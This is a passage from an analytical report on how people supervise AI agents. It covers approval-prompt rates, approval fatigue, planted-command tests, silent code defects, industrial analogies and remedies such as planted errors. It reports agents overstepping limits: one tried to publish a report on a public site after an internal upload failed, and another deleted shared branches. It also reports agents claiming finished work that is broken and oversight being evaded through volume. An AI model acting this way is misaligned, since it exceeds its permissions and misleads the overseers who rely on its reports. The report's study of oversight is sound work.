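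The comparison by experience also partly reflects who the experienced users are. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start.

People can also reasonably intervene less when an agent gets better. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

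### Approving prompts and rejecting plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). This rate doesn't show whether they still read the prompts.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than prompts, and it probably is, since a plan describes the user's goal in ordinary language while a prompt often shows a line of code. But users may also reject a plan that contains no error. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, who described going back and forth over a plan until it suited them, a process that normally includes rejecting drafts.

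The two percentages also apply to very different numbers of decisions. At these rates, people would reject an average of 0.4 plans and 1.5 prompts in a task with one plan and 50 prompts.

Many users have turned off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, and such a program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The 97% figure therefore excludes actions that users had already decided not to review.

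*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents' handling of files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. People who choose auto-approval and have no trouble don't file reports, so the 80 cases can't show how risky auto-approval is.

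### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to approval prompts after seeing many of them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is higher.

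One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Another, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, said they would just test the result and ship it without reading anything. Only the first is a case of fatigue, since the second person is short of time and would presumably read more with a later deadline.

People also choose which requests to check closely. In the survey, 77% said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. This is a reasonable way to handle hundreds of prompts, provided that people can recognise the dangerous ones at a glance.

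Users often can't tell from an approval prompt what they are authorising. In 31 of the 290 file reports, the prompt didn't show what would happen to the files. A request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Even a rested user who reads the whole prompt can't judge the request without opening the script.

Checking takes time even when the prompts are clear. In a simulation by the researcher Ting Yan, described below, participants needed an average of just under 8 seconds per action. At that pace, 300 prompts would take about 40 minutes.

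### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic's August article also reports an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did no harm if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands.

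Chance can't explain the low figure, because with so many testers the 95% confidence interval runs only from about 12% to 16%. The setting is a bigger problem. The testers were working in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder were destroyed, and their loss from an error in the formula for the value of a check was close to zero. Approving a destructive command in a disposable environment may not be a mistake. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of practitioners said they were more willing to grant permissions in a controlled or isolated environment. A developer whose own work is at stake would probably do better than 13.6%.

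The test was also easier than real work in other ways. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. The command was also plainly dangerous, while real harmful commands can look like the "setup.py" request.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue may not explain all of it. Only testers whose sessions produced at least 50 prompts could see the dangerous command that late. If those testers tended to click quickly from the beginning, the rate would drop even if nobody's attention had faded.

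Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused, so their sensitivity (d′) is unknown. If they refused 3% of safe commands, the share of all prompts that ordinary users reject, their d′ would be about 0.8 overall and 0.2 after 50 prompts, where 0.2 is barely better than guessing. The imaginary Reviewer C has a d′ of about 2.

Anthropic published the experiment to justify a change to its product, and worse performance by the participants strengthened its case. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an outside developer, accepted that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about protection from malicious instructions.

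Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The rate should be much lower in ordinary sessions, which haven't been flagged. A model, rather than a person, also graded the harm. Still, the users were working on their own projects, and approving actions manually didn't prevent the harm.

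### Approving everyday errands

People can do much better when there are fewer prompts and the wording is plain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 attempted actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

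The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the seven unrequested ones and 94% of the necessary ones. These rates give a d′ of about 1.8, close to Reviewer C's.

Some of the approvals were probably deliberate. Of the 34 people, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the approval rate for unrequested actions falls to 32%. It is harder to explain why 12 people let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet and 12 let it read private messages. Neither action had real consequences, because the day was a simulation.

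Another group of 35 people first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. For each kind, they could allow the action, forbid it or have the agent ask each time, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent then asked about actions they hadn't requested, they approved 67%. Evidently, people who want to be consulted aren't necessarily strict when asked. The comparison with the 40% is imperfect because these people saw only the actions they hadn't already allowed or forbidden, and Yan recruited some of them later.

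### Checking the finished work

Many people check what an agent has produced but not the individual steps. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable record of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was right. Others skimmed the changes, and some trusted the agent most in programming languages they didn't know, where they were least able to catch a mistake.

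Not all the developers worked this way. One read and approved every line of code going into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The interviews took place in mid-2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, and watching a two-minute job is less useful than watching one that runs for an hour.

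The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, described earlier, shows how badly such checks can fail. Each of the 36 participants completed six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect that the supplied tests missed in two, and had a visible defect in two, where the tests failed and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

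Participants readily noticed the visible defects, but this is a weak test of attention because they could not hand in the work without a passing result. They found and fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures for which they gave a rating.

Participants did more than run the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, and one task shows why the extra checks often failed. The agent's code was meant to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, though in five of these they did not recognise what it meant, much like the people in the spacecraft simulator who opened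 the right readings and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If this holds more widely, Claude Code's most frequent users are not necessarily better at catching its errors, even if they interrupt it more.

Participants wore smart glasses that recorded where they looked. Across all participants, those who fixed a silent defect made fewer fixations (pauses of the eye on one point) per minute. But among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another, fixing a defect went with more fixations per minute. Gaze was therefore not a reliable guide to who would succeed, and an employer who tracked it could misjudge a particular worker.

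Time was a better guide to whether participants fixed the silent defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. They also spent more of that time not typing, 62% when they fixed the defect compared with 43% when they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone on making the repair or waiting for the agent to make it. But reading and thinking don't involve typing, so software that measures activity could rate a careful reviewer as idle.

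A visible failure may have made participants more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This result needs to be replicated, because those 11 defects involved only six people and detection overall was about the same before and after a visible failure. The success rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen their earlier results, but their confidence barely changed.

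| Test | What people had to catch | How common it was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, paid testers | A clearly dangerous command | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers | A silent defect in finished code | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% (found and fixed) |
| Yan, people approving every action | An action outside the assigned task | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |

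People caught the largest share of errors in the tests where errors were most common, as signal detection theory would predict. The tests also differed in wording, difficulty and what participants had to lose, so the table can't show how much of the difference in detection rates comes from how rare the errors were.

### Wrong advice at Amazon

In March 2026, an engineer's reliance on an AI agent contributed to an outage at Amazon. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays reports of four serious incidents on the company's retail website in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out.

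Amazon says only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and neither account makes clear which one. In that incident, according to the company, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems let an engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have. It also says none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

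Amazon has a point about the safeguards, since one engineer's mistake shouldn't be able to take down part of a large shop, whether or not an AI tool suggested it. But "unrelated to AI" goes too far if the engineer made the mistake by following an AI tool's advice. Amazon also has a commercial interest in how people see this. It sells its coding agent Kiro and had set a goal for 80% of its engineers to use it weekly, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, which covers an earlier incident. Amazon disputes the description of that incident too.

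The agent in this incident gave a recommendation, and an engineer made the final decision. Amazon doesn't say in its account whether the engineer checked the advice. Checking it against the wiki might not have helped, because the engineer would have found the same outdated information there and could easily have taken it as confirmation. Only a source independent of the wiki, such as a test on the current system or a colleague who knew that system, could have exposed the error.

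Amazon's response is also in dispute. Fortune (2026) cites a Financial Times report that a senior vice president described plans in an email for senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by less senior colleagues. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. Both accounts could be true if managers discussed the idea and then dropped it.

### Agents in logistics and plants

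Much less is known about how people supervise agents outside programming. Anthropic's February sample covered 998,481 agent actions from other companies' systems. Nearly half were in software engineering, and no other industry accounted for more than a few percent. A person appeared to be involved in some way in about 73% of the actions, but this is an upper limit because the model that classified them sometimes found human involvement where there was none. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so people were less involved in the tasks that were probably hardest to check.

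The sample included a few physical jobs. Agents that moved containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories scored 2.9 out of 10 for autonomy, which suggests they followed fairly explicit instructions, while agents that traded cryptocurrency scored 7.7. Anthropic couldn't tell whether these actions were real or simulated.

In logistics, Deloitte reports that the freight company C.H. Robinson used more than 30 AI agents to process over three million shipment tasks in 2025, with a 30% gain in productivity. That is more than 8,000 tasks a day, and spending one minute checking each would take about 17 people working eight hours a day. Deloitte's figures cover output and don't show how many tasks anyone checked. Such deployments were still unusual. In a survey by the software supplier ORTEC, reported in Supply and Demand Chain Executive's *Logistics Leaders Still Holding Back on Agentic AI Implementation*,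 only a small minority of organisations had active pilots or deployments at the end of 2025, and 42% weren't exploring agents.

Research on AI agents in manufacturing and process plants has focused on whether they can do the job. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) tests the feasibility of agents that issue control commands in a modular production system. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) proposes testing an agent's changes in simulation before they reach the machines, while people retain oversight. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI advice to plants, calls for operator training and accountable approval before any deployment. These papers offer designs and requirements, but a requirement for approval doesn't show how carefully an operator would read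 each request.

Some of the better evidence from another kind of work comes from Alibaba's trial with customer-service workers, who did worse when the software called them in after a customer had become frustrated. A design in Supply Chain Management Review would also call people in selectively. One agent monitors the supply chain continuously and brings in other agents to forecast demand or simulate stock, and planners receive an alert only when a performance target is at risk. This would spare planners thousands of routine checks, but even a planner who studied every alert carefully would miss a problem that the monitoring agent failed to flag.

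## Which lessons from industrial systems apply to AI agents?

Companies have supervised optimization systems for decades, while most published data on AI agents come from programming. Experience with the older systems can help predict what will happen when agents reach factories and warehouses, but only if agents resemble those systems in the ways that affect how much people check them.

| Feature | Ordering system or plant controller | AI agent |
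|---|---|---|
| How often errors occur | Usually rarely, if the system is well maintained | Often in finished work, rarely in any single action |
| How soon errors show | A minute for a box that's too small, days for an order, months for slow drift | Seconds for a failed test, possibly never for a silent defect |
| Whether people can undo them | Excess stock can be sold off at a loss, but a ruined batch is lost | Usually yes for code with saved versions, no for a sent email |
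| Which actions are possible | Listed quantities or settings, often within numerical limits | Whatever its tools and permissions allow, in any order |
| How fast decisions arrive | A batch of orders a day, or one set of moves a minute | Often faster than a person can read them, especially from several agents |
| Whether the overseer could do the task | Yes for one order, no for forty van routes | Often, but less so in an unfamiliar programming language |
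| Whether it explains itself persuasively | Usually shows a number and little else | Gives a fluent account of its work, which may be wrong |

By the earlier formula, checking is worth more when errors are common, which should keep people checking an agent's finished work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About 41% often found that an agent had claimed to finish a job when parts were missing or broken, and 39% often got output that was plausible but wrong.

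Any single action is much less likely to do harm, so a developer may read the code closely and still approve the agent's requests without reading them. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. This habit is reasonable for harmless actions, but 21% of developers often approved requests to read passwords or other sensitive files without close review. All these figures are self-reported, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions as incomplete, careless or otherwise unsuitable.

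When Anthropic used a model to classify nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). But a job with 300 actions and the same mix would include 2.4 irreversible ones on average, and if they occurred independently, 91% of such jobs would include at least one. The supervisor would have to notice two or three important requests among hundreds of routine ones.

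An agent's explanations can also make its errors harder to catch. If an ordering system proposes 480 cases of milk instead of 48, the number looks absurd to the manager. An agent might propose the same order and add that a local festival will raise demand. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. A good explanation can help a reviewer find a mistake, but only if the reviewer checks it against another source.

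### An agent can look for another route

The biggest difference between industrial systems and AI agents is what they can do. A predictive controller changes only the settings on its list, within set limits. If its maximum temperature is 120 degrees, it can't set the temperature to 121, and it can't email a supplier for a different chemical. When it reaches a limit, it stays there, even if it then misses a target.

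An agent that runs into an obstacle may try something else. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check stopped it. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of an agent's requests, saw it continue with a different approach, and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the intended boundary.

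People also tend to set an agent's limits in words, which are less exact than a maximum temperature. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

Software that turns such words into enforceable rules makes mistakes too. Yan had a language model sort 120 software tools by what they could do, then simulated rules forbidding each kind of action. The rules let through 14% of the tools they should have blocked, and stopped 4% of those they should have allowed. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate for ordinary ones may be lower.

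Even a reliable limit on each action can fail to catch the combined effect of several actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside that action. For example, an agent might be allowed to read customer records and email suppliers. Each request looks fine alone, but together they could send the records to a supplier. A predictive controller has some protection against this kind of problem because its model forecasts the combined effect of all its moves on the readings it must keep within limits. It can still miss effects that engineers left out of the model.

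Agents in factories may also do more lasting damage than coding agents. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) notes that later stages of industrial work depend on the physical results of earlier ones. A plant can't unmix a batch of chemicals the way a programmer can often restore an earlier version of the code. Data from programming may therefore understate the harm that missed errors cause in factories.

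Companies can make an agent more like an industrial controller by restricting what it can do. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* describes a design in which agents run production by issuing function calls, commands that the surrounding software carries out. If engineers allow only a short list of these commands and put numerical limits on each, the way operators have supervised industrial controllers should be a fairly good guide to how people will supervise the agent.

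Many commercial agents already have narrow jobs. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted a selection of companies for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government. They found that customer-facing agents typically had tightly restricted tasks, such as extracting information from submitted documents. These restrictions give the agent less freedom to solve unexpected problems.

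### Five predictions

Industrial experience suggests five predictions about how people will supervise agents. They are easier to get right than real forecasts, because much of the evidence from programming was already public when they were made.

*A high approval rate will reveal little about how many errors people catch.* Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A careful reviewer could have that approval rate, but so could one who rejects 3% of prompts at random, just as the imaginary Reviewers A and B shared an override rate. Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the planted dangerous commands, but the company didn't publish their overall approval rate, so the experiment can't show whether testers who approved more requests caught fewer dangerous ones.

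*Checking will decline with repetition.* This also has support, mainly from the same experiment, in which testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. The cause is less clear, but Salerno and colleagues suggest repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get the work done, rather than growing trust. These causes call for different responses, because a break would help a tired reviewer but would put more pressure on one with a deadline in an hour.

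*People will move from approving each step to intervening when something looks wrong.* Plant operators made this change long ago. A controller adjusts settings every minute, and the operators step in when they see a problem. The programming data mostly support this prediction for agents. Experienced Claude Code users auto-approve more often than new users, but they also interrupt more often.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched an agent's output and intervened when needed. They intervened most often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% reported intervening to stop the agent from running a risky or destructive command, perhaps because such commands are rare or because developers don't notice them.

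Many people also seem to want planned checkpoints. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a way to adjust a coding agent's freedom, includes a survey of 21 experienced users. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at important milestones, while two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that "stepping in at exceptions" describes only part of the change.

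Software companies are also moving users to supervision by exception. At Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, an automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. It first explains the problem to the agent, which can often try a safer approach. Users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats that use the reviewer. A user who rarely sees a prompt may have chosen to supervise this way, or may have kept the default setting.

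*Settings chosen for convenience will quietly change how much control people have.* Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The share who had written rules allowing some commands without a prompt was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Like clamping, these settings change how much freedom a system has without changing the visible signs of control, but they give the system more freedom, not less. An operator who clamps a controller leaves it switched on but takes away most of its freedom. A developer who allows every Python program still sees prompts for other actions, but the agent can now do almost anything.

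Yan's experiment suggests that people may not notice when they have less control over an agent. Participants who set standing rules saw 10.9 prompts on average, while those who approved every action saw 18. The group with rules let through 60% of the agent's unrequested actions and the other group let through 40%, yet Yan found no reliable difference in how much control the two groups felt they had. Only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through ran automatically under a rule. Participants approved the other 133 themselves, so the removal of prompts explains only a small part of the result. People who have set rules may assume that the remaining requests are acceptable, though the experiment didn't test this.

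*Some workers will reject useful agents, as some operators switch off good controllers.* This prediction is untested. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% of developers sometimes worked without an agent because they could finish a job more quickly or easily alone, 51% because they wanted to practise a skill or understand a problem, and 38% because correcting the agent would take more effort than doing the work themselves. These can all be good reasons, and rejecting an agent counts as disuse only if the agent would have helped.

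Anthropic argues that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. It cites an outside estimate that one of its models could succeed about half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. By comparison, only 0.1% of Claude Code's turns lasted longer than about 42 minutes. But the company acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures a person's working time and the second measures the agent's. Many users may also have no five-hour tasks to hand over.

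Workers' own opinions can't settle the question either, because people can misjudge whether a tool is helping them. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers believed AI tools made them faster, although they took 19% longer when using the tools. Newer agents may well save time.

| Prediction | Evidence so far | Data from factories or warehouses that would test it |
|---|---|---|
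| Approval rates reveal little about detection | Supported in programming | Each reviewer's approval rate, alongside the share of planted errors that the reviewer catches |
| Checking declines with repetition | Supported in programming, cause unclear | Detection of errors planted at random times over several months, with a record of workload |
| People move from approving steps to handling exceptions | Mostly supported in programming | Approvals, interruptions and the reasons for them, from each worker's first day with the agent |
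| Convenience settings quietly change control | Supported in programming | Weekly records of the agent's permissions, compared with what staff believe it may do |
| Some workers reject useful agents | Untested | Results from similar jobs randomly assigned to people with or without an agent, and a record of who switches it off |

Companies may soon be able to collect these data. *AI could make a quarter of warehouse decisions autonomously by 2028* (Peachey, 2026) reports that more than half of surveyed organisations expect AI to make or carry out over a quarter of their operational warehouse decisions by itself by 2028. This expectation covers AI in general, so some of those decisions may come from ordinary optimization systems.

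### Will agents make oversight worse?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Developers can't list every sequence of actions an agent might take, so testing before release can't find every failure, and someone must judge the agent's actions while it works. That person is usually also the user, who wants the job done and has to follow a plan, a stream of actions and the agent's own account of them. The more work the agent takes over, the less the user practices the skills needed to judge that work.

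Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to AI agents and add a problem that ordinary controllers don't have. Developers can train an agent on people's approvals. Suppose tired users approve 95% of short, confident plans but only 80% of longer plans that admit uncertainty. If the developer treats approval as success, training will favour short, confident plans, even if the longer ones are more often correct. Those short plans then make it easier for users to approve without thinking.

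Alibaba's packing software is a partial precedent for AI agents, since workers overrode it less often after the company adjusted the software's instructions to suit their habits. But packers could see whether the items fit, while a user who approves an agent's plan may never learn that it was wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't measure it in a working agent. Some of their evidence for declining skills also comes from settings unlike workplace supervision, such as a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. Their answer to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines is stronger. A search engine gives its user a document to judge, while an agent's user must follow and authorise a series of actions as they unfold. The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues also gives little reason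 to expect quick adaptation, because people with more experience of agents were no better at catching silent defects.

Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for when agents are too fast and too numerous for people to review their actions. Suppose ten agents each take an action every ten seconds, and a reviewer needs eight seconds to judge one. Reviewing the resulting 3,600 actions an hour would take eight people working without a break. Reid and colleagues warn that saturation can continue for a long time before a visible failure, because most unreviewed actions will still be fine.

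Copies of the same agent can also share a flaw. A store manager who misunderstands a refund rule affects one store, but a hundred copies of an agent could make the same mistake in a hundred stores on the same morning. An auditor may spot a repeated error more easily, but it could do a lot of damage before the audit. So far this is mostly a concern about the future, since the companies Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected several agents on purpose.

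Anthropic views the same shift away from step-by-step approval more favourably, arguing that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters and doesn't require approving every action. In its data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. A person can therefore give the agent more freedom and still take part in important decisions. Refineries are a reasonable precedent, because an operator who had to approve every valve movement would have less time to notice a tank overfilling.

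An agent can ask for help only when something leads it to stop, and a silent error may not. Many of the reasons for stopping that Anthropic lists also have little to do with danger. In 35% of cases the agent was offering a choice between approaches, and in 11% it was seeking approval or confirmation before an action.

Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave AI agents more freedom were replacing step-by-step approval with other safeguards. They compared the freedom developers gave agents in 11 kinds of work with their use of various safeguards, and none of the 110 comparisons was statistically significant. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve more requests without close review. Only 20% of all the developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.

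The survey doesn't rule out the more favourable view, because developers who give agents more freedom might watch them more closely in ways the comparisons didn't cover. Still, developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more requests, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

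Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. They may have stronger checks later, before their code reaches a hospital or a plant. Without such checks, this difference would suggest that people are not moving their attention to the decisions that matter most.

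## What keeps people checking, and when is another safeguard better?

Telling people to check does little, and showing them a system's failures during training helps mainly with failures of the same kind. Clearer feedback, like Zara's, may change how often people accept a recommendation without making them check it. Other remedies change the work, for example by having people do the task themselves for a while or by planting errors for them to find. Several of these help, but even in the more favourable tests people missed a substantial share of errors.

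### Handing the task back

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), participants watched an automated engine display during a simulated flight while they did a tracking task and managed fuel. The experiment had three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes and then returned it to the automation. In another group, only those whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did this. The remaining participants left the automation on throughout.

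All participants detected few failures in the first 40 minutes of automation. The two groups that then took manual control for ten minutes detected significantly more afterward. The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it can't show whether the benefit lasts a whole shift.

Running a process by hand makes a person look at the readings and see how they respond, practice that Bainbridge thought operators lose. A change of activity may also have revived bored people.

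Practising manual control can cost little. In the earlier example of a plant that saved €800 a day by leaving its controller free, ten minutes of manual control in each of three daily shifts would give up about €17. The operator should choose a calm period, because taking over near a limit could cause the accident that the practice is meant to prevent. A store manager could practise by working out the milk order once a week before looking at the system's figure.

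Handing the task back only to people who monitor badly would require even less manual work. But the employer would have to know who was missing failures, and real failures are usually too rare for the employer to tell.

### Planting errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and co-authors, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications and found that people became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, with no consistent loss in their ability to recognise one. Planting extra targets should therefore help by making people expect them.

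In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested this with students who searched displays of letters. In one experiment, 32 students looked for a T or an O among similar shapes, with 50 planted targets mixed into 150 ordinary displays. Detection of the ordinary targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that the students looked sooner at letters resembling the target planted most often, but didn't inspect more letters.

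In another of their experiments, some students saw planted targets of only one kind. Their detection of the other kind didn't improve, so a warehouse would probably have to plant every kind of error it wants managers to notice.

These gains also required many planted cases, which made up a quarter of the displays in the eye-tracking experiment. A manager who approves 50 real orders a day would need about 17 false ones to match that proportion, and reviewing them at three minutes each would take about 50 minutes a day.

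Other research is less encouraging about false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) tested whether planted targets could replace a second reader of mammograms without adding work. Using artificial images and student-age volunteers, they compared pairs of observers with single observers who saw many planted targets. In their more realistic experiment, the planted targets raised both detection and false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity. Each experiment had only seven pairs, so they could easily have missed a modest gain.

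The difference may lie in the task. A student who looks directly at a T can usually recognize it, so expecting more Ts leads to few false alarms. A manager may still be unsure about an order for 60 cases after looking directly at it, so expecting more errors will probably lead the manager to reject more good orders too.

Occasional drills are unlikely to keep people alert for long. Chen and Howe cite experiments in which the effect of a short burst of frequent targets wore off within a few dozen trials, fewer than the manager's orders in a day. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier study tested seven remedies and only such bursts, with feedback, improved detection of rare targets, though they also increased false alarms.

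An employer has some reason to give staff feedback on planted errors without congratulating them on every sound order they approve. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further towards not reporting targets in studies that told them after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. The comparison is between different studies, so other differences between them may contribute to the larger shift.

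### What planted errors can measure

Airports have tested screeners with planted threat images for years. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the results measure performance, using 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The software added a threat to about 2.9% of bags.

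The researchers compared these scores with results from covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But they found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the planted images, so the planted-image scores overstated how well they detected real items.

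Screeners' scores rose over the four years, perhaps because the screeners improved or because they came to recognise the images. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners considered about a third of such images unrealistic. Operators could also come to recognise planted orders, for example if the false ones always had round numbers.

Suppose a warehouse plants 20 wrong orders and the manager catches 5. The estimated detection rate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 47%. The table shows how the interval narrows with more planted orders. The last column assumes that the manager approves 50 orders a day and that 3% of them are planted.

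| Wrong orders planted | Caught | Estimated detection rate | 95% interval | Working days needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 25% | 11–47% | 13 |
| 100 | 25 | 25% | 18–34% | 67 |
| 400 | 100 | 25% | 21–30% | 267 |

The first audit can't distinguish a manager who catches just over one error in ten from one who catches nearly half. If a colleague catches 9 of 20, or the manager catches 9 after a training course, the difference could easily be due to chance. Quadrupling the sample only roughly halves the width of the interval, so a precise estimate soon requires many planted errors.

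A small audit can still reveal a serious problem. Someone who truly caught 80% of errors would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of catching 5 or fewer out of 20, so an employer who sees a result that low knows the checking is bad, though not exactly how bad.

Comparing individuals takes far more data. Buser and colleagues needed between 93 and 189 planted images per screener in six months to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Reaching 0.9, which they consider ideal when a score affects someone's job, took between 357 and 728.

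An employer with ten managers could instead give each 20 planted orders and pool the results. If they caught 50 of the 200, the interval for the group's detection rate would be roughly 20% to 31%. That is precise enough to decide whether the ordering screen needs a redesign, but not to identify which manager needs training. The employer should also record how many good orders the managers rejected, because a manager could catch every planted error by rejecting every order.

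### Giving people information before a recommendation

A recommendation can narrow what people think about. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested a way around this with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. When a flight can't reach its destination, the pilot must choose another airport. The researchers built four versions of a tablet tool to help with that choice and gave each version to eight pilots.

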